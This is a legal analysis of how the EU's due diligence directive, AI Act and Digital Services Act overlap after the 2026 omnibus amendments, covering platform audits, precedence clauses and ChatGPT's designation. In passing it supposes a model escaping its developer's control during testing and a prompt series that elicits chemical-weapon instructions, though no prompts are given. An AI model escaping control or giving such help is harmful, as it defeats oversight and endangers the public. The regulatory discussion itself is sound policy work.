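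Raising the thresholds is a crude way to reduce overlap. The 2024 text would have covered an American AI developer with €1 billion of sales in the EU, but the directive no longer does. It also no longer covers an American clothing company with the same sales, even though that company has no AI model to assess and probably no very large platform. Alphabet, which has duties under all three laws, remains covered. Companies still in scope gain time, since the 2024 text would have required the largest of them to start complying in July 2027.

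The new scoping exercise also relieves suppliers, because companies will generally not send them questions at that stage. The drawback is that a company can miss harm that nobody has documented. Under Recital 40, the authorities should not penalise a company that follows the rules and still fails to identify an impact.

The deleted climate plan would have required companies to align their business with the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Lawmakers judged the requirement disproportionate and legally uncertain. AI developers would have had to consider how to power their data centres, which the AI Act's duties on systemic risk do not address.

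Omnibus I also narrowed consultation to people whose rights or interests a company's activities directly affect or could directly affect. Companies no longer have to consult them when deciding to suspend a business relationship or choosing monitoring indicators. Omnibus I also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability and added Article 1(4), which clarifies that the CSDDD leaves other laws on human rights and the environment intact unless they impose general due diligence duties.

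A less noticed change deals with duplication more directly by barring member states from adding to or departing from the directive's rules on most of the core steps, including identifying, prioritising and preventing harm. Without this limit, a company could have faced different versions of the same process in different countries. Member states may still pass more specific due diligence rules for particular products, services or situations, and recital 38 mentions emerging risks as a reason to allow this.

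### The Digital Omnibus on AI: later deadlines and one supervisor

The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. This time lawmakers had a deadline, because the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over the Act's list of product-safety laws delayed it. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June, and the Council agreed on 29 June. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

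The regulation postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. According to Recital 40, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. That is a good argument for a delay, but not for weaker rules. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

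National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the regulation as a broad pause, and the regulation also adds prohibitions. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not intended to generate such material, its provider breaks the ban only if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate.

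For companies with both models and platforms, the larger change is in supervision. The AI Office now has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act for two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and courts
- systems that are very large platforms or search engines, or are built into one

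The AI Office, rather than national authorities, would therefore normally supervise a chatbot that Google builds on Gemini. This reduces the number of supervisors without removing any duty, and it could improve supervision if the AI Office has enough experts. Graux and colleagues had warned that the AI Office lacked a guaranteed budget and had to compete with wealthy AI companies for staff. The new regulation requires the AI Office to receive adequate resources but sets no amount.

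### Duties the AI omnibus left in place

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which cover general-purpose models, did not change, including the classification of models with systemic risk and the four duties on their providers. The only amendment nearby removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. The Commission now only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. Developers can still rely on an adequate code, although according to recital 41, following one does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

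Oversight of AI systems inside very large platforms is now somewhat better coordinated. Recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessment the first point of entry and allows the Commission staff who enforce the DSA to ask the AI Office about an earlier or parallel assessment under the AI Act. Authorities should also take account of fines a company has already received for the same conduct.

The first-entry rule offers limited relief because it is in a recital, which helps to interpret the law but cannot cancel a duty in its articles. It also concerns AI systems, not the underlying models that Article 55 covers. A company that runs its own advanced model inside a designated search engine must still evaluate the model under the AI Act and assess the service under the DSA. Both assessments might cover whether the model helps people make weapons, but the DSA assessment would also have to cover matters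 such as how the search engine ranks election news.

Lawmakers created a way to remove real duplication, but only for products. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products such as toys or medical devices where product-safety law already protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection must not fall. The regulation requires the Commission to specify these cases by 2 August 2027, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the deadline as 2028.

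A similar rule could let a developer reuse parts of its model evaluation in its DSA assessment, and later in its CSDDD due diligence. This would address much of the complaint about duplicated work without exempting anyone from looking for harm. Regulation 2026/1744 contains no such rule for models with systemic risk, and it amends neither the DSA nor the CSDDD.

### The wider Digital Omnibus and the DSA

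The AI amendments were part of the Commission's digital package of November 2025. The wider Digital Omnibus, which deals mainly with data, privacy and cybersecurity, is a separate proposal that lawmakers did not enact with the AI amendments in July 2026.

Any cut to the DSA's risk duties is more likely to come from a further review. The Commission's DSA report examined links with 54 other laws. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission could envisage a far-reaching simplification of digital legislative framework*, the Commission said it did not intend to reopen the DSA but wanted to identify areas for further thought. CADE's *The Commission published a report assessing the Digital Services Act’s interaction* adds that the findings will feed into a "digital fitness check", the Commission's broader review of its digital laws.

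### Objections to the evidence and the procedure

Some critics accept that the rules are too complicated but object to the remedy. The Brussels think tank CEPS analysed Omnibus I for the European Parliament and concluded that the proposal fell short. CEPS's *We have a case of sustainability reporting overload* (2025) agrees that companies are struggling with the EU's sustainability rules, but says the Commission focused too narrowly on reducing the number of companies covered. Lawmakers then went further by raising the CSDDD's thresholds.

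Eight civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had prepared the proposal without an impact assessment or a public consultation, and had relied on closed meetings dominated by industry. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission had not properly justified treating the proposal as urgent, and that this and other procedural shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. The finding was not binding, and Parliament adopted its position on the law the following month.

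A flawed procedure weakens the claim that the duties' costs outweigh their benefits, because the Commission would normally compare the two in an impact assessment. It does not show that the cuts were wrong. The evidence on costs consists of surveys, counts of duplicate rules and estimates for a different law. Supporters of the cuts have offered no comparable estimate of how much harm the newly exempt companies would have prevented through due diligence.

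Such an estimate would have been hard to make because no company had yet had to comply with the CSDDD when lawmakers cut it back, though national due diligence laws, such as those in France and Germany, could have supplied some evidence. The directive requires the Commission to consider, in a report due by July 2031, whether to bring companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover back into scope.

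## The case against relying on companies' own risk assessments

In *Risky business?*, the legal scholars Griffin and Fornasari (2025) doubt that companies do less harm when they assess their own risks, as both sides in the dispute over cutting these duties tend to assume. They argue that the CSDDD and the DSA leave political questions to corporate risk managers and so strengthen the companies lawmakers wanted to restrain. They wrote before lawmakers agreed on the final cuts to the CSDDD, but the features they object to survived. The cuts did remove the EU-wide liability rules, which they had already thought too weak to change much.

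Part of the critics' argument is a prediction about how companies and regulators will behave. So far, this prediction can be tested only with evidence from the DSA, because the largest platforms have published risk assessments and audits under it every year since late 2024.

### How a political question becomes a company procedure

The argument starts with the vagueness of the laws' goals. People disagree about what good "civic discourse" is, and about how much more shoppers in rich countries should pay so that workers in poor ones earn more, whereas people who disagree about the details of nuclear safety still all want to avoid an accident. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the DSA's other goals, such as public health and mental wellbeing, as similarly vague and contestable.

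The law leaves the company to decide what counts as a risk, how to score it and which countermeasures are enough. Griffin and Fornasari trace the methods companies use to enterprise risk management, which companies developed to protect their own business. Companies using that approach look for the most profitable balance between the cost of harm and the cost of preventing it, and they rarely ask whether the business itself is the problem. A platform can, for instance, blame abuse on malicious users and ignore its own decision to promote whatever keeps people scrolling.

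Clothing brands can require suppliers to respect labour rights while setting prices and deadlines that make this impossible. The CSDDD lists changes to how a company buys among its measures, but it doesn't define a fair price or deadline. Griffin and Fornasari understate the directive when they say that none of its articles creates a concrete duty to reform such practices.

Outside checks start from the company's choices. Auditors don't want to be responsible for interpreting an unclear law, so they check whether the company followed its own procedure. A regulator that objects to the result has to prove that the company's reading of the law was unreasonable, and the company can rebut this just by showing that its reading was one of several defensible ones.

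The people at risk influence a company's assessment mainly through consultation, and the company decides how much weight to give their views. It has most reason to listen to groups that can hurt its sales or reputation. Groups that can pay for scientific studies and lawyers can also more easily sound authoritative, while workers in poorer countries often depend on organisations in richer ones to speak for them.

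If Griffin and Fornasari are right, companies will improve their paperwork but change little else, and regulators will mostly enforce procedure. They point to some early signs. The first DSA enforcement decision on risk assessment concerned TikTok's failure to assess its TikTok Lite service before launch. French courts applying a national forerunner of the CSDDD focused on whether companies had a plan and largely deferred to them on its contents.

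### What the auditors checked

The first public audits fit the prediction well. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews what all nineteen of them concluded about systemic risk. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out seventeen. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. At least three recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own assessment, but didn't suggest that any particular feature should have had one.

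Only X received negative opinions on these duties. The auditors declined to give an opinion on AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating them. The public therefore got no independent opinion in the cases where a problem seemed most likely.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, shows how heavily auditors relied on the companies' own standards. EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and it audited Facebook against the text of the DSA plus any definitions Meta supplied. For example, the DSA has rules for users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Meta's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but found no place where EY called any of Meta's definitions insufficient. At YouTube, EY inspected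 the criteria for scoring risks, apparently without questioning them, and gave no assurance about the design of the algorithms.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was tougher. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X also leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, a policy it had counted only as a safeguard even though it may also add to the risk. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The DSA therefore allows a critical audit, but a company can easily avoid having a second one.

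Auditors have struggled with more specific duties too. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the audits of nineteen services and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms checked the labelling of influencers' paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and some checked it less rigorously.

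Still, Tech Policy Press reports that in the first round of audits every company except Wikipedia received a negative overall verdict for failing to meet all the mandatory rules. Only X received negative opinions on systemic risk, so the others that failed must have done so on other duties.

Reported audit results have since improved. According to KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. Because these three categories add up to 100%, the figures appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. If so, the results look better when an auditor gives a negative opinion in one round and declines to give one in the next, as happened at X.

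### What the companies wrote

The most direct test of progress is Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), in which two European civil society networks compared the assessments that platforms published in late 2024 and late 2025. They looked only at risks to elections and civic discourse, and rated the second round on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong":

| Company | Examines its own design | Breadth of risks covered | Outsiders can check effectiveness | Openness about staff and consultation |
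|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| **Google** | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| **LinkedIn** | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| **TikTok** | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| **X** | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above "limited", the middle of the scale, on anything. Liberties and EPD found no substantive progress since the first round. The companies still mainly blamed "bad actors" for the risks, as Griffin and Fornasari had also noticed in early reports by Google and Meta. The companies listed many countermeasures but published no baseline figures or measurable results, and described meetings with outside groups without showing that these had changed any countermeasure. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services differ in their users and in how political influencers work on them.

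Liberties and EPD campaign on these issues and could judge only what companies chose to publish. A platform may have measured its results and kept the figures private. The two groups also scored only the second round, so a small improvement would be hard to see. However, What to Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) similarly concludes that social media platforms still had not adequately assessed the risks of paying people for content, even though they had launched or retired several payment features during the year.

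Some early assessments are hard to obtain. The Commission refused a request for a large platform's 2023 report, and the European Ombudsman (2026) found maladministration in the case.

### The European Board's reports

Companies could learn from one another if a regulator compared their work. The DSA gives this job to the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. Each year it must identify the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, along with best practices for reducing them. It published its first report in November 2025.

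In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) concludes that the Board's report mostly compiles what companies and civil society groups had already written. The Board did not show which risks are most common or how they vary between countries, and readers usually cannot tell which source supports which claim. It listed countermeasures without judging whether they work, and declined to call any best practice.

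Watolla compared the platforms' 2024 reports and found differences that the Board could have examined. Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, LinkedIn, TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a "medium" risk on one platform is worse than a "medium" on another. Facebook put the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before countermeasures and tier 2 after them, but outsiders can learn little from that drop without the evidence behind it.

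One of Watolla's criticisms, that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised, seems mistaken. According to the sentence she quotes, the report does not give an overview of such risks.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026) partly addresses the critics' concerns in its second report, from July 2026. The Board now sorts some countermeasures by type of service, such as social media or online marketplaces, and lists the studies it used. It also acknowledges that business models aimed at keeping users engaged can lead to designs that make risks worse. But it again names no best practices, leaving these to future editions, and still warns companies not to treat the report as guidance on how to comply.

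### Can repeated rounds raise standards?

Defenders of the DSA can reply that two or three rounds of assessments are too few to judge it by. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* proposes a "virtuous loop" in which companies publish assessments, civil society criticises them, and the Commission considers how companies dealt with the criticism when deciding whether they complied. Guidelines on consultation would not bind companies, but a company that ignored them would risk breaching its legal duties.

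Griffin accepts part of this reply in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, which describes how outside critics can turn a risk to the public into a risk to the company, such as a fine for ignoring discrimination. She expects well-funded groups to do this more successfully than others, but doesn't think companies can shut down the argument altogether.

Some evidence suggests that the loop has started to work. Eurochild, a children's rights network, says that the Board included its findings in the first report. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025 and uses them as a benchmark when it enforces the DSA's separate article on children. Sarah K (2026) writes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that the EU is now testing companies' risk assessments over children's safety and addictive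 design. Cases about design go beyond the missing paperwork that Griffin and Fornasari expected regulators to pursue.

However, the loop depends on the Commission rewarding consultation. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* predicts that if the Commission does not, civil society will have less influence than before the DSA. Company lawyers would take over from policy staff and advise against any meeting the law does not require, because the company might later have to defend each suggestion it rejected. CELE's *The Bleak Future of Human Rights Impact Assessments in the Technology Sector* adds that compliance teams tend to be cautious, which on a platform can mean removing lawful speech.

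The timing also limits what the comparison by Liberties and EPD can show. Google and LinkedIn dated their second-round assessments August 2025, three months before the Board's first report. The assessments published in late 2026 are the first in which companies could have used that report. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of assessments and audits that researchers can search across companies and years, which should make the next comparison easier.

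### From platforms to AI models

The complaint about vague goals is weaker for AI models. The AI Act defines systemic risk and the DSA does not, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes. The Code of Practice also requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation raises some of the same disputes as civic discourse, but almost everyone agrees that a man-made pandemic would be bad. Developers can also test repeatedly whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen.

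Almost the same complaint about discretion applies to AI developers, who set their own risk limits much as Meta decided what "frequently" means. Better tests can show how dangerous a model is, but deciding how much danger the public should bear is still a political question.

Outsiders will also find AI developers harder to check than platforms. The AI Act does not require a published yearly audit of each model. Under the Code, a developer has to publish a summary of its Model Report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Civil society groups therefore cannot compare Model Reports as Liberties and EPD compared platform assessments. Oversight of AI developers depends much more on whether the AI Office examines the substance of what it receives.

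For some AI products, the DSA will partly fill this gap. The European Union designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so ChatGPT's first DSA assessment is due around the end of the year. The public may not be able to read it until early 2028 if publication takes as long as it did for the first platforms, whose assessments came out about 19 months after designation. The Commission has also investigated whether X assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok before deploying it, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

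### What would count as improvement

Longer reports and better audit scores would not show that companies had reduced harm. Liberties and EPD ask platforms to publish measurable results, explain why they chose one countermeasure over another, and show what consultation changed. For example, a video platform that changed its recommendations to protect teenagers could report how often they saw self-harm clips before and after, and compare them with a group still using the old version. Independent researchers could then use the DSA's data access rules to check the figures.

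Better audits would be easy to recognise because auditors would explain how they interpret the law, test the algorithms themselves and give opinions even while the Commission is investigating. It would also be encouraging if a company kept an auditor that had criticised it.

For AI models, the most convincing evidence would be decisions that put the developer at a disadvantage, such as delaying a release because a test result crossed a limit it had set in advance. Outside evaluators would need enough access to repeat the test. The AI Office could also compare successive versions of each developer's Framework to see whether the developer loosens its limits as its models become more capable.

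## Which law prevails when duties conflict

Article 1(3) of the CSDDD, the precedence clause, sets out when another EU law overrides the directive. It is the main factor in whether a developer that has assessed a model for the AI Office must repeat the work for a national due diligence authority. Lawyers can read the clause in two ways. Under the displacement reading, the AI Act and the DSA replace the CSDDD's duties wherever they deal with the same risk. Under the accumulation reading, a company must meet the duties in every law that covers it, and the CSDDD yields only where the company cannot obey both the directive and the other law.

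The accumulation reading fits the clause and the case law better. A ruling of April 2026, however, gives companies one good argument for displacement.

### The conditions in Article 1(3)

The first sentence of Article 1(3) leaves intact the duties that other EU laws impose to protect human, employment and social rights, the environment and the climate. A company therefore cannot use the CSDDD to escape duties of this kind in the AI Act or the DSA. The second sentence deals with the opposite case, in which another law overrides the CSDDD. As the European Union's consolidated text words it, this takes four conditions:

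- A provision of the directive conflicts with a provision of the other law.
- The other law is an EU legislative act. The AI Act and the DSA are, but the Code of Practice is not, so a developer cannot set aside a CSDDD duty by pointing to the Code alone.
- The other law pursues the same objectives.
- Its obligations are more extensive or more specific. Either is enough.

Even then, the other provision prevails only "to the extent of the conflict". If a DSA rule on timing overrode the CSDDD's for a video platform, the CSDDD would still require the company to consult the people affected, remedy harm and examine its suppliers.

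The clause compares individual provisions, so the Commission would find it hard to rank whole laws, as BIICL wants it to. The AI Act has more specific rules on testing a model, while the CSDDD has far more extensive rules on suppliers.

It is also uncertain whether the laws meet the condition about objectives. All three aim to protect fundamental rights, so they easily meet it if their objectives are defined that broadly. But the AI Act's duty to protect a model against theft less obviously has the same objective as a duty to prevent human rights abuses.

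### How the Court of Justice reads "conflict"

No company has duties under the CSDDD yet, so no court has applied Article 1(3) to one. The best guide is a similar clause in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a general EU ban on misleading and aggressive selling. Under Article 3(4) of that directive, EU rules on specific aspects of unfair selling prevail over the general ban if the two conflict. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, has explained what "conflict" means in this clause.

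The leading case is the CJEU's *Wind Tre* (2018). In 2012 Italy's competition authority fined the phone companies Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000. They had sold SIM cards with internet and voicemail services already switched on, without properly telling customers that the services existed or what they cost. A regional court annulled the fines because it thought telecoms law governed the matter and only the telecoms regulator could punish the companies.

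The CJEU disagreed, holding that a conflict "goes beyond a mere disparity or simple difference" and exists only if no "unifying formula" allows the two rules to coexist. The specific law must impose obligations incompatible with the general ones and leave the company no discretion. EU telecoms law specified what companies had to put in their contracts but had no rules on charging people for services they had not asked for. It also applied "without prejudice" to EU consumer protection law, which the Court took to mean that the general ban still applied.

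In *Wind Tre*, the Court also wrote that the general directive applies only where no specific EU provisions regulate the aspect in question. A company could therefore still argue for a different result if the specific law did cover its conduct.

That situation arose in the CJEU's *Lidl Italia Srl v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM)* (2026). Lidl had sold pasta in packaging that stressed its Italian origin, although a significant share of the wheat came from other countries. The competition authority fined it €1 million under the general ban. Lidl replied that only the EU's food information regulation applied, and the Italian law enforcing that regulation set a maximum fine of €24,000.

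This time the specific law covered the conduct, and the Court accepted that both laws aimed to protect consumers from misleading information. It still found no conflict, because the general ban mainly protects consumers' economic interests and fair competition, whereas the food rules also concern health and safety. The two laws therefore complement each other, and the authority could apply the general ban.

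The Court added that, in principle, authorities may not use the general ban to prohibit a food practice that meets all the requirements of the specific rule. This did not help Lidl, because the food law also prohibited its packaging.

Article 1(3) of the CSDDD uses the word "conflict" in much the same way as the older clause in the consumer directive, and adds the condition about shared objectives. There seems little reason for it to displace more than the older clause does. The consumer directive bans certain conduct, while the CSDDD mainly requires a company to look for harm and deal with it. A second duty to look for harm usually just adds to the company's work, whereas a second ban on the same conduct can leave it unsure what it may do.

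### Article 1(4) and national due diligence laws

Article 1(4), which lawmakers added in 2026, suggests that the duties apply together, because it leaves other laws on human rights and the environment intact unless they impose general due diligence duties. In recital 36 of the amending directive, the European Parliament and Council explain that due diligence processes "complement, rather than replace" specific legal obligations, and give product safety law as an example. Much of the AI Act works like product safety law, so the recital suggests that a company should expect to comply with both the Act and the due diligence directive.

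The exception raises a question about the DSA, whose rules for large platforms are also called due diligence. These rules cover one service rather than a whole company, so they are probably specific duties that Article 1(4) does not affect. If they were general duties, the ordinary test in Article 1(3) would determine which law prevails.

Under Article 4, member states may not depart from most of the directive's core steps, but they may be stricter on other points, such as consultation and remedies. They may also make more specific rules for particular products, services or situations, so a member state could probably require extra due diligence for software that ranks job applicants.

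A national due diligence law covering the entire AI industry would be legally doubtful. Recital 38 rules out national due diligence rules for "an entire sector" but allows rules for "specific sectors of activity". These phrases are hard to reconcile, and a government that wanted to regulate AI developers would have to argue that it was regulating a kind of product.

Article 1(3) covers only conflicts between the directive itself and other EU laws, so it would not settle a clash between one of these stricter national rules and the AI Act. The usual principle that EU law takes precedence over national law would apply instead.

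### The AI Act's and DSA's own clauses

Recital 9 of the AI Act, as quoted by BIICL, says the Act applies "without prejudice to existing Union law" on subjects that include fundamental rights, employment and the protection of workers. The CSDDD appeared in the EU's Official Journal a week before the AI Act, but a company might object that it was not "existing" law because lawmakers adopted both on 13 June 2024. Under this recital and the first sentence of the CSDDD's Article 1(3), each law leaves the other's duties intact, much as telecoms law did for consumer protection in *Wind Tre*. The parallel is imperfect because the telecoms clause was in an article, while recital 9 only helps to interpret one.

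Article 2(4) of the DSA lists laws that the DSA leaves unaffected, including EU law on consumer protection, product safety and personal data. It names neither the AI Act nor the CSDDD, both of which were adopted later. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) found that where the DSA overlaps with other EU laws, lawmakers have generally included a rule for deciding which law applies. Where several laws require platforms to handle complaints, it found duplicated procedures rather than conflicting obligations. Authorities surveyed by the Commission reported few disputes over which of them was competent.

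A platform could also argue that the DSA displaces a national duty to assess its service. The DSA fully harmonises its subject, so member states should not add their own requirements on matters within its scope, and the CSDDD works through national laws. The argument seems weak, since a member state that passes such a law is carrying out an EU directive. It would be stronger if the national law went further than the directive requires.

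Recital 118 of the AI Act comes closest to letting one law displace another, although it concerns the DSA and not the CSDDD. Under the recital, AI systems and models built into a designated platform or search engine are subject to the DSA's risk management rules, so the "corresponding obligations" in the AI Act should be "presumed to be fulfilled" unless there are significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. Lawmakers evidently know how to let one assessment count for another, but Article 1(3) of the CSDDD has no such presumption.

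### The two readings

BIICL expects companies to argue that the AI Act displaces the CSDDD because the AI Act is the special law and the CSDDD the general one. Their best argument from the text is that Article 1(3) would do almost nothing if it applied only where a company could not comply with both laws, because laws that require risk assessment seldom conflict in that way. There would then be little reason for the clause to mention "more extensive or more specific" obligations. Companies can also cite the defence from the Lidl ruling and argue that a second assessment of the same danger may cost a lot and find nothing new.

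Filodiritto's *Compliance through Assessing Fundamental Rights* treats the duties as cumulative unless lawmakers coordinate them. It warns that organisations using high-risk AI may have to assess its impact twice and may also face two sets of penalties, which raises the separate question of double punishment.

Clauses of this kind are often only a safeguard, which answers the companies' textual argument. Lawmakers writing a directive for nearly every industry could not check it against every other EU law, so they included a rule for the rare clash. The accumulation reading also need not create as much extra work as Filodiritto warns. A company subject to two laws may generally use the same tests, interviews and data for both, and Article 8 of the CSDDD entitles it to use independent reports and other suitable resources.

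### A hiring system

A software company large enough to fall under the CSDDD might sell a program that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the company to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 8 of the CSDDD requires it to look for harm arising from its own operations, which include designing the program. The company can use the same study of discrimination for both, so the two articles do not conflict.

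The CSDDD requires the company to consult the people whose rights or interests its products could directly affect, or their representatives, and job applicants clearly qualify. BIICL notes that the AI Act has no such requirement and suggests that the CSDDD should arguably prevail. BIICL is right that the company must consult, but neither law has to prevail, because the AI Act does not forbid consultation. Article 1(3) of the CSDDD could not give the directive priority, as it only lets other laws override it.

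BIICL also argues that large providers of high-risk AI should consult workers more widely, because AI could affect millions of jobs in the EU. The 2026 definition of stakeholders makes this argument harder to maintain, because a worker who loses a job as employers in general use more AI is only distantly connected to any one provider's system.

The case is harder if the program passes every check in the AI Act, but a group representing applicants complains that it ranks women lower after a career break. Under Article 14 of the CSDDD, if the complaint is well-founded, the company counts as having identified the harm and must act. The company could cite the Lidl ruling to argue that an authority may not object to a product that fully complies with the more specific law.

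The authority could reply that it is only requiring the company to deal with harm it now knows about, not banning the program. Recital 36 supports the authority, since it treats due diligence as an addition to product safety rules. The company might also struggle to show full compliance with the AI Act once there was good evidence that its program discriminated.

Employers who buy the program may have to assess its impact on fundamental rights before using it, because Article 27 of the AI Act requires this of some users of high-risk systems. This requirement is the source of Filodiritto's double assessment. It applies mainly to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, so an ordinary retailer or bank would not have to assess a hiring program, but a large private hospital group might. The hospital group would have to describe how it planned to use the program, who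 might be harmed and how staff would oversee it. It could then include the results in its wider due diligence under the CSDDD.

### Yearly and five-yearly reviews

A company that reviews its platform every year satisfies both the DSA, which requires a yearly risk assessment, and the CSDDD, which requires a review "at least" every five years. A yearly review is therefore the kind of unifying formula that rules out a conflict under *Wind Tre*.

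Displacement would change little for the platform itself, which needs a yearly assessment under either reading, but it could matter for the rest of the company. If a firm runs a video platform and also makes phones, the DSA assessment covers the platform but not the phone factories. The firm cannot use its yearly DSA report to justify ignoring the factories, but the DSA does not require it to review them every year.

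Companies may have to review their measures under the CSDDD sooner than every five years, because reasonable grounds to suspect new risks also trigger a review. If a company finds in its yearly DSA assessment that a new recommendation algorithm is steering children towards self-harm clips, it could hardly justify waiting four more years to review those measures.

The wording of the laws also resolves other apparent conflicts between them. For example, the CSDDD's limit on questioning smaller business partners applies only to the CSDDD's own assessment, so a developer can still ask a small data supplier for information it needs under the AI Act.

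The CSDDD protects a company from penalties merely for addressing a less significant harm later, if the company has set its priorities properly. The company must still address that harm on time if the AI Act requires it. It can comply with both laws by acting sooner than the CSDDD requires.

### ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, it was the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that people can use to query more or less the whole web, whatever form the results take. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web when it answers. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

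*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the DSA's designation threshold. But many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and it is not yet clear how far the designation covers them. The Commission's decision does not appear to separate the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They see a case for treating chat without search as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks along with those of search.

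Assume that the model behind ChatGPT has systemic risk under the AI Act. Recital 118 then matters a great deal to OpenAI, but it covers less than it may seem to, because only one of the four duties in Article 55 of the AI Act has a close equivalent in the DSA:

| Duty under Article 55 of the AI Act | Closest DSA duty | Likely effect of recital 118 |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing** | Assessment of the service and its algorithms, with no set method for testing models | Little |
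| **Assess and reduce systemic risks** | Articles 34 and 35 | Strong for risks that arise within ChatGPT |
| **Report serious incidents to the AI Office** | No close equivalent | None |
| **Protect the model and its infrastructure** | No close equivalent | None |

The news site Forkast says that complying with the DSA's risk rules is generally enough to satisfy the corresponding duties in the AI Act. This is fair for risk assessment, as long as the "corresponding" duties don't include those in the other three rows.

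Even within the second row, the presumption applies to a model only to the extent that the model is part of the designated service. If OpenAI sells the same model to other businesses through a programming interface, the DSA assessment of ChatGPT does not cover what those businesses do with it.

The exception for risks that the DSA does not cover matters most for catastrophic risk. A chatbot that helps a user make a pathogen could count as a public health risk under the DSA. The DSA is much harder to apply to a model that escapes its developer's control during internal testing, before it becomes part of any service, so the AI Act's duties would remain in full for that risk.

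OpenAI therefore has a difficult choice about how to describe ChatGPT. If it argues that the designation covers only search, it has less to assess under the DSA, but it weakens its claim that the DSA assessment also satisfies its AI Act duties. If it accepts that the designation also covers chat, the presumption applies more widely, but so do the requirements for yearly assessments, audits and researchers' access to data.

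Under recital 32 of this year's Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office could still investigate OpenAI after the company completes a DSA assessment.

Some of the DSA's duties have no counterpart in Article 55 either. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that OpenAI will have to examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers, because the DSA expressly protects media pluralism. OpenAI will also have to account for its advertising system. If OpenAI's sales in the EU are large enough, the CSDDD would cover the rest of its business, including suppliers, from July 2029.

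### Secret security findings and consultation

A real conflict is most likely over the information a company has to share. Suppose testers find a series of prompts that reliably makes a model explain how to build a chemical weapon. The AI Act requires the developer to protect the model and reduce the danger, while Article 13 of the CSDDD requires it to consult people whom the model might harm and give them "relevant and comprehensive information". If the developer gave the prompts to everyone it consulted, somebody would probably leak them.

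Article 13 gives the company room to avoid this. The company must provide information "as appropriate", and the duty does not override the EU's protection of trade secrets. The people it consults may make a reasoned request for more information, and the company must give written reasons if it refuses. It could tell them what kind of weapon was involved, how serious the danger was and what it had done about it, without disclosing the prompts. Because the article allows this discretion, there would be no conflict under the strict test in *Wind Tre*.

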